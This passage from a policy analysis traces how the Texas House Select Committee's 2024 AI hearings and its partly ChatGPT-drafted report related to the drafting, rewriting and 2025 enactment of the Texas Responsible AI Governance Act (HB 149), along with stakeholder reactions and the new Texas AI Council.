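According to the report's disclaimer, staff produced the text with the help of a large language model. They extracted the audio from the five-and-a-half-hour hearing video and uploaded it to a transcription service, which returned a transcript with a timestamp and a confidence score for each word. They split the transcript up and gave it to the model, which summarized the testimony, drafted a table of contents and helped organize the written submissions. Staff then used further queries to pull out striking quotations and recommendations. People did the editing, proofreading and much of the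 research, and the committee stated that it had given no confidential information to the language models.

Capriglione told Pluribus News that the tools included ChatGPT and that the first draft was "a little clunky". Some passages lacked context, and the committee's clerk spent days editing the draft. Much of that work was checking that the software had captured quotations and recommendations accurately. Capriglione still thought AI had saved time and made the report more thorough, because the software "never got tired".

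The 50-page report is thorough but uneven. It lists 73 recommendations under the witnesses' names, but some aren't recommendations. One of Persily's 11, for example, is a remark that AI helps both good and bad actors. Scherer has one recommendation and a single paragraph of testimony, while Lease's section is more than seven pages long. The report also mixes testimony with background material, such as a federal list of AI risks and a Red Cross appeal on autonomous weapons, so readers can't always tell what a witness said.

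A few passages would mislead a legislator who relied on them. Hamilton had asked ChatGPT about AI and cybersecurity and kept getting answers about climate change. The report presents this as an example of "poisoned" data, but an irrelevant answer is not evidence that anyone tampered with the training data. In the pages on Cates, the report says the Federal Election Commission outlawed political robocalls. The ruling, issued in February 2024, actually came from the Federal Communications Commission and restricted robocalls with AI-generated voices. It is unclear whether such errors came from the software, the editors or the witnesses.

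### What the committee endorsed

The committee wrote in the report's introduction that including a recommendation "does not signify endorsement", and in the conclusion that the full House should seriously consider many of the recommendations. Both statements can hold, since a committee can think an idea deserves debate without supporting it. But the committee didn't identify which recommendations it meant, and the witnesses had made conflicting requests, such as prison terms for deepfakes and a preference for civil penalties.

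The report is therefore not proof that the committee supported a particular policy. Texas Policy Research obscured this by presenting witnesses' proposals, including a ban on deepfakes in political advertising, under the heading "Legislative Recommendations". The committee's own position was more general, in that it expected the House to pursue a statewide AI framework along with separate bills on single subjects.

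A short technical passage in the report may have influenced later legislation. The committee compared HB 2060's definition of an AI system with a newer one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and noted that states had preferred the newer version in more recent laws. In 2025, SB 1964 closely followed the OECD definition. The drafters could easily have found it elsewhere, so this is only weak evidence of the report's influence.

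### The hearing of 1 October

The committee's second hearing covered transportation, health care, and licensed and unlicensed industries, followed by a session on recommendations. Only the three Republican members answered the initial quorum call, according to the minutes (Texas House, 2024).

The Texas House's *Witness List* (2024) for that day names 23 people. The panel on licensed industries included the State Securities Board, the Texas Bankers Association and the Texas Association of Broadcasters. Accenture, a consulting firm, and X Corp., which owns the social network X, sent witnesses for the unlicensed industries. No consumer or civil liberties group is on the list, although three such groups had testified in April. The minutes give only the topics, so the House's video is a better record of what the bankers, broadcasters and technology companies said.

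Health care has the fullest written record. The main source is *House AI & Emerging Technologies Interim Hearing* (2024), a summary by the Texas Association of Health Plans, a trade group whose chief executive, Jamie Dudensing, testified. It agrees on the main points with Grimes (2024), a lobbyist for emergency physicians writing in *Texas Legislative Update*. Both describe worries about whether small and rural hospitals could afford AI and about keeping people involved in care.

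Caroline Chung, chief data officer at MD Anderson Cancer Center, told the committee that the center had tested a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found it inaccurate for cancer patients. Its developers had built it with data from patients with normal immune systems. Chung also described a model for diagnosing COVID in adults' lungs that failed on children's. A developer could test such a product honestly, disclose every data source and still sell it to a hospital where it doesn't work. Chung therefore recommended testing models on each hospital's own patients and monitoring them over time.

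Ezequiel Silva, a radiologist who spoke for the Texas Medical Association, thought doctors and the technology should share liability for mistakes. He asked whether a doctor might also be liable for missing a diagnosis after choosing not to use an AI tool. When Leach asked whether patients could keep their data out of such systems, Silva knew of no formal way to opt out.

In written testimony for the Texas Association of Health Plans, Dudensing (2024) argued in detail that any general AI law should exempt insurers. The group said that the Texas Department of Insurance could already regulate insurers' use of AI and that a second set of rules might conflict with the first. It pointed to a Connecticut bill that would have treated insurers as compliant if they followed the state insurance commissioner's AI requirements. It also asked for risk-based rules with definitions from national bodies.

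Much of the testimony concerned prior authorization, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before agreeing to pay. One health plan had used AI to read faxed requests, which cut a full business day from a process that usually takes one to three. The group said Texas needed no new protections here, because only a doctor can decide that care is not medically necessary. That rule is a safeguard, but it doesn't specify how closely the doctor must examine a case that software has already flagged for denial.

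The group's request on outside vendors is harder to accept. It wanted the law to hold vendors responsible for their own violations and not to penalize insurers for problems beyond their knowledge or control. It acknowledged that insurers may not be able to see fully how a vendor's AI works. An insurer could then avoid responsibility by buying a tool it cannot inspect, unless the law also required it to check the tool's results.

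Anh Selissen, TxDOT's chief information officer, told the committee that software had cut invoice processing from three weeks to 27 seconds and that an incident detection system had reduced secondary crashes by 29 percent, according to GovTech's *TxDOT CIO Shares Department's AI Successes Before House Committee*. In March, Capriglione had said 13 seconds, probably about the same invoice system, so neither figure deserves much weight. The crash figure matters more, but GovTech doesn't say what period or roads it covers.

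In the session on recommendations, Zach Whiting of the Texas Public Policy Foundation suggested separate obligations for those who develop, deploy and use AI, and wanted people to know when they are dealing with AI. He described how Colorado and the European Union put extra duties on "high-risk" systems that make consequential decisions. He also urged Texas to consider the European approach of treating some uses as unacceptable, such as manipulating people's behavior or giving them social credit scores.

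### No sign of a second report

The committee had written in May that it planned further hearings and reports. According to the lawyer Elizabeth Ross Hadley, the proclamation allowed additional reports "as needed" but did not require them. No second or final report turns up in searches, so the May 2024 report was probably the only one. The October testimony dealt more directly with private business, but there seems to be no official written summary of it.

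The committee did not continue into the 2025 session. The Office of the House Parliamentarians' *Synopsis of Proposed Changes to the House Rules of Procedure* describes the transfer of the committee's subject matter to a new standing committee, Delivery of Government Efficiency, which also heard testimony on AI. According to the Senate Research Center, the statement of intent for TRAIGA cites testimony before both committees.

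## How the work of 2024 led to TRAIGA

Capriglione wrote every version of TRAIGA, but much of the drafting took place separately from the Advisory Council and the Select Committee. He also chaired the Innovation and Technology Caucus, an informal group of legislators that asked outsiders for written advice on AI law. The caucus released its request for information on 22 January 2024 and closed it on 15 March, six days before the council's first substantive meeting and 18 days before Phelan created the Select Committee.

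It drew 47 responses from businesses, trade associations, consumer groups, nonprofits and academics. Capriglione summarized them at a stakeholder meeting on 14 May, in slides titled *AI Stakeholder Meeting* (2024). Respondents agreed that Texas should regulate only high-risk uses, name a single enforcement agency, and give different duties to developers and deployers (the businesses that put a system to use). They also wanted Texas to align its rules with frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the OECD. They opposed licensing, new rulemaking and a private right of action, which would let individuals sue.

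Respondents disagreed about which uses were high-risk, whether outsiders should test the systems, and who should bear the cost of compliance. They also disagreed about the European Union's AI Act and Colorado's SB 205, a similar bill that Colorado's governor could then still veto. The slides give no count for any of these points. Consumer groups often favor private lawsuits, so "agreement" against such lawsuits may mean only that most respondents opposed them.

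The slides also outline a bill that would ban some uses of AI and create extra duties for systems that made or controlled consequential decisions. The most ambitious proposal was an annual safety report for any model that outperformed the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Nothing like it appears in the bills Capriglione later filed. The outline covered only private actors, because he expected the rules for government to come from the Advisory Council.

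### The Senate's inquiry

The Senate was also studying AI in the private sector. The Texas Senate Committee on Business & Commerce had to recommend a "responsible regulatory framework" for AI development and ways to protect the music, film and broadcasting industries from unauthorized use, according to its *Minutes* (2024). The committee heard invited testimony on 27 August, at a hearing that also covered a state energy fund.

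Crawford told senators that more than 100 of the state's 145 agencies were using AI in some form, The Texas Tribune reported. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports proposed audits for companies that rely on AI in important decisions, and notices telling people how a system evaluates them. She also pointed out that few employers had done the audits New York City requires for automated hiring tools. That supports stronger enforcement, but it also suggests that requiring assessments by law may achieve little by itself. Renzo Soto of TechNet, who had testified to the Select Committee in April, thought lawmakers almost had to proceed industry by industry.

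Senators repeatedly asked which other states and countries Texas could use as models. Some seemed persuaded that Texas should regulate private companies, and Sen. Lois Kolkhorst spoke of a possible "dystopian world". The committee's chairman, Sen. Charles Schwertner, later sponsored TRAIGA in the Senate.

### From the outline to HB 1709

Capriglione had planned to circulate a first draft in the summer and file a bill in November. He released the draft on 28 October and filed HB 1709 on 23 December. The table compares these texts with the May outline and the final law, HB 149.

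| | Outline, May 2024 | Draft, October 2024 | HB 1709, December 2024 | HB 149 as enacted, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Seven, including manipulation, social scoring and untargeted facial recognition | A similar list, with emotion recognition banned unless the person consents | A similar list, without emotion recognition | Most bans depend on intent. Those on social scoring and biometric identification cover only government |
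| Duties on high-risk systems | Risk policy, impact assessment, notice, reports of harm | The same, with assessments twice a year and duties for distributors | Yearly assessments and a narrower test for "high-risk" | None |
| Private right of action | No | Yes, for court orders against banned uses but not damages | No | No |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general and licensing agencies | Attorney general, and licensing agencies if the attorney general recommends it |
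| Sandbox | Yes, details open | Up to 36 months | Up to 36 months | Up to 36 months |
| Council | An "AI Commission" | Eight members, can make rules | Ten members, can make rules | Seven members, no binding rules |

Capriglione said more than 300 industry experts and others had contributed to the October draft, according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmaker unveils sweeping AI bill for 2025*. He gave stakeholders until 18 November to comment. Government Technology's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft* reports that the 41-page draft incorporated recommendations from responses to the request for information, such as limiting the rules to high-risk systems. But Capriglione went against the respondents by allowing some private lawsuits and giving a new council power to make rules.

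If a company gave an AI score 40 percent of the weight in hiring and an interview 60 percent, Capriglione's October draft, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, would treat the score as a "contributing factor" because the employer considers it along with other criteria. The company would have to assess the system twice a year, assign a competent person to oversee it, and explain its role to a rejected applicant, who could appeal.

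Capriglione's HB 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, covered only a "substantial factor" in a decision, meaning one that was likely to alter the outcome and weighed more than any other factor. The 40 percent score would not have been covered. The bill also defined a consumer as someone acting in an individual or household context and excluded anyone acting in an employment context. A job applicant might therefore have had no protection even if the score alone decided the outcome. The exclusion was probably a drafting mistake, since the bill listed employment among its consequential decisions.

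HB 1709 raised the fine for an ordinary violation that a company failed to fix from $5,000–$10,000 in the October draft to $50,000–$100,000. A commentary in Bloomberg Government, *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025), argued that the bill would impose the strictest AI restrictions of any state.

### What HB 149 dropped, and why

HB 1709 never reached a House committee. On 14 March 2025, the last day for filing bills, Capriglione replaced it with HB 149, which kept the name TRAIGA but removed the high-risk category and the duties attached to it. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025), an analysis from a government relations firm, notes that the sandbox was virtually unchanged.

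The main replacement for the high-risk duties was a ban on developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the enacted law, a disparate impact (a worse outcome for a protected group, whatever the motive) alone does not prove intent. The company with the hiring tool would violate TRAIGA only if it meant to discriminate. Other employment law would still apply, but TRAIGA doesn't require the company to check for bias or tell applicants about the score.

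The rules on illegal sexual images changed in a similar way. The earlier texts were too broad, banning any AI system "capable of producing" such images, which could have covered many ordinary image generators. The enacted ban may be too narrow, because it requires "sole intent" and a developer with any other genuine purpose could avoid it.

HB 149 as filed would still have let people appeal AI decisions that harmed their health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights, and would have banned AI systems that discriminated by political viewpoint. The enacted text, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, has neither provision. It instead bans systems built with the sole intent of impairing constitutional rights.

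The House passed the bill 146 to 3 on 23 April. The Senate passed it 31 to 0 a month later, after Schwertner added exemptions for hospital districts and higher education, according to *Texas Senate approves TRAIGA, the landmark Texas Responsible AI Act* (2025) by TCAI, an AI transparency group. The House accepted the Senate's changes 121 to 17. Abbott signed the bill on 22 June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

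Explanations for the retreat differ. Spencer Ward, who directed the technology caucus, said the new bill better reflected what stakeholders had told legislators. Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* reports that free-market and libertarian groups had attacked HB 1709 as a "blue-state model", and that the Trump administration's relatively hands-off approach to AI strengthened their case. The law firm Goodwin (2025) dates the change to immediately after the Republican victories of November 2024, which is too early. Capriglione filed HB 1709 with its high-risk duties intact nearly seven weeks after the election, so the criticism of early 2025 fits the dates better.

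Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested that legislators might have scaled the law back to discourage Congress from imposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. But according to *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Capriglione said he had filed the bill before Congress raised the idea. Brown's theory could therefore explain some later amendments but not the March rewrite. Abbott had the moratorium in mind by June, when he said in his signing *Message* that he was approving HB 149 because it was unclear what federal law would ultimately require. Congress later left the moratorium out of its budget bill.

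### How the definition of AI changed

Capriglione reused HB 2060's definition of an AI system, including its learning requirement, almost exactly in the October draft. In HB 2060 the definition only guided what the Advisory Council studied, but in the draft every duty on business depended on it, so a company using a hiring model that no longer learns once in use could have argued that it had no duties.

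HB 1709 closed that gap by defining AI as machine learning and related technologies that use data to train statistical models, so that computers can do tasks normally associated with human intelligence or perception. The fixed hiring model would count because its developers trained it on data. A loan program that applied thousands of handwritten rules probably wouldn't, even if it rejected the same people as a trained model.

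The enacted HB 149 covers any machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs", such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. This wording is close to the OECD's definition and to the one in SB 1964. It is Texas's broadest definition of AI, though the enacted version of TRAIGA requires the least of businesses. The fixed hiring model clearly qualifies, and the loan program might if combining rules to reach a conclusion counts as inference.

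The Select Committee's May 2024 report set out the OECD definition and may have contributed to the final wording, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive. Capriglione, who chaired the committee, used two other definitions in the months after the report. He also knew about the OECD's work from the request for information, since respondents had wanted Texas to align with it.

### What the Select Committee can take credit for

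The statement of intent in the Senate Research Center's analysis of HB 149 refers to witnesses at the Select Committee and its successor who warned that unchecked AI may "inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make mistakes that hurt consumers. This is good evidence that the bill's backers used the testimony to justify acting, but not that the testimony determined the bill's contents, because HB 149 bans intentional discrimination and does little about the inadvertent kind. The October draft addressed the witnesses' concerns much more closely.

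The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) says that a Select Committee recommendation led to HB 149's sandbox. But Capriglione's slides already included a sandbox on 14 May, two days before the committee's report was due, so the idea cannot have come from the published report. The committee may still have contributed, since someone could have suggested a sandbox at the hearing on 29 April.

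The influence of other governments' laws is easier to document. The law firm Covington described the October draft as modeled on Colorado's AI law and the EU AI Act, with bans on "unacceptable risk" similar to the European ones. Capriglione sat on the steering committee of a multistate group of legislators working on AI, and MultiState found that his original proposal followed many key features of a Connecticut bill by the group's leader, Sen. James Maroney. The May outline also lists the European and Colorado laws as current developments.

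The Advisory Council's role is harder to trace. The Tribune reported that the council submitted its report in December 2024 and that its findings informed the 2025 legislation, but did not specify which findings. TRAIGA continues one part of HB 2060 by adding AI systems to the inventories in agencies' regular technology reviews. Capriglione wrote both laws, so the first probably inspired the second. That doesn't show that the council's findings mattered, because he could have proposed another inventory without reading the results of the first.

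Insurers have the best claim to have changed the text. The Texas Association of Health Plans had already asked the Select Committee for an exemption when the Insurance Council of Texas, whose members include more than 400 companies, wrote to Capriglione about his draft. It objected that:

- state law already banned unfair discrimination by insurers, whatever tools they used
- the draft treated age as a protected trait, although car insurers may use age to set rates
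- the attorney general and other bodies would regulate companies that already answered to the Department of Insurance
- the draft created new private lawsuits
- "contributing factor" was too vague to comply with

HB 149 addresses most of these points. It exempts insurers from its discrimination section when insurance law already covers them, and it gives no other agency power to regulate the business of insurance. The exemption also covers developers of AI that insurers use. These provisions match the insurers' requests closely enough to suggest that the requests influenced the bill, but the insurers made them through both channels, so only part of that influence can be credited to the Select Committee.

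### The dispute over the final law

The Texas Public Policy Foundation supported HB 149 because the bill would give companies regulatory certainty, a sandbox and protection from expensive lawsuits (*TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 out of the Texas House*). David Dunmoyer, who runs its technology campaign, told the Tribune that the bill sought "compliance rather than punishment". Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute, who had criticized the first bill, called the rewrite a "sensible course correction". Capriglione told IAPP that Colorado regulates high-risk uses, while Texas tries to prevent and respond to harm from misuse.

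The Texas Civil Justice League, a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, welcomed the ban on private suits and the protections for defendants who act in good faith, but raised constitutional doubts in *AI Regulatory Legislation Clears House Committee*. It said Texas courts may lack jurisdiction over out-of-state companies with too few contacts in Texas, which could make the law "largely unenforceable". This seems overstated, because a company that sells its AI to Texans will usually have enough contacts. The problem is mostly with developers who do no business in the state. The group also thought a provision on how to interpret the law might violate the separation of powers, but did not explain why.

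Texas Policy Research advised legislators to vote against HB 149 unless they amended it substantially. It objected to the new council, the burden on developers and the addition of about 20 state employees. The Legislative Budget Board estimated the cost at about $24.9 million through August 2027, more than three times its estimate for SB 1964. The law limits this cost by letting agencies skip a new duty in any year when the Legislature hasn't funded it.

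During the session, Texas Policy Research also asked for exemptions for small businesses and open-source developers. HB 1709 had both, but Capriglione dropped them when he removed the duties they were meant to soften. In *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*, the group later cited a national report that criticized complex state AI rules and mentioned TRAIGA. The concern about paperwork applied far more to HB 1709 than to the final law, which requires no routine reports from most private companies, although health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

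Others thought the law too weak. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, called the rewrite "far more minimalist" than the first bill. MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025) described the result as a retreat from robust regulation and a victory for industry groups. Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin liked the bill's focus on real harms rather than "sci-fi scenarios". But Welch objected that people could not sue companies that violated their rights, and argued that without lawsuits such laws often amount to "nice words and sentiments".

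Welch had a good point, because the law leaves people dependent on an attorney general with limited powers. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Courts presume that the company used reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. The attorney general can also issue an investigative demand under TRAIGA only after receiving a complaint through an official web page, which the office did not have to open until 1 September 2026, eight months after the law took effect. The fines are large, at up to $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot fix, but they matter only if the state brings cases.

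Capriglione's own example of those fines suggests that the law's reach is easy to overestimate. He told IAPP that an insurer whose AI wrongly denied coverage to 5,000 homeowners could be liable for each denial. But the insurer probably would not have broken any of the law's bans. A wrong denial is not intentional discrimination, and the exemption for insurers would usually cover even intentional discrimination.

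### The Texas AI Council

TRAIGA also created the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council. Like the old Advisory Council, it has seven seats and relies on DIR for support, but it is a separate, permanent body with no legislators and no seat for DIR. The governor appoints three members of the public, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker appoint two each. Members serve four-year terms.

Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, the council must study the rules that apply to AI, identify laws that impede innovation, recommend improvements to the sandbox, and train state and local officials. It must also evaluate whether technology companies have undue influence over regulation or use AI to censor competitors and users. But it cannot issue binding rules or overrule an agency. HB 1709 would have let it set standards for ethical AI and guidelines for judging safety, privacy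 and fairness.

Appointments to the Texas AI Council were still pending in about August 2026, and news searches through early December turn up none. The eight people named in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025) were appointed to SB 1964's board, not the council. Unless the council gets its members soon, legislators will start the 2027 session without the study it was supposed to give them.
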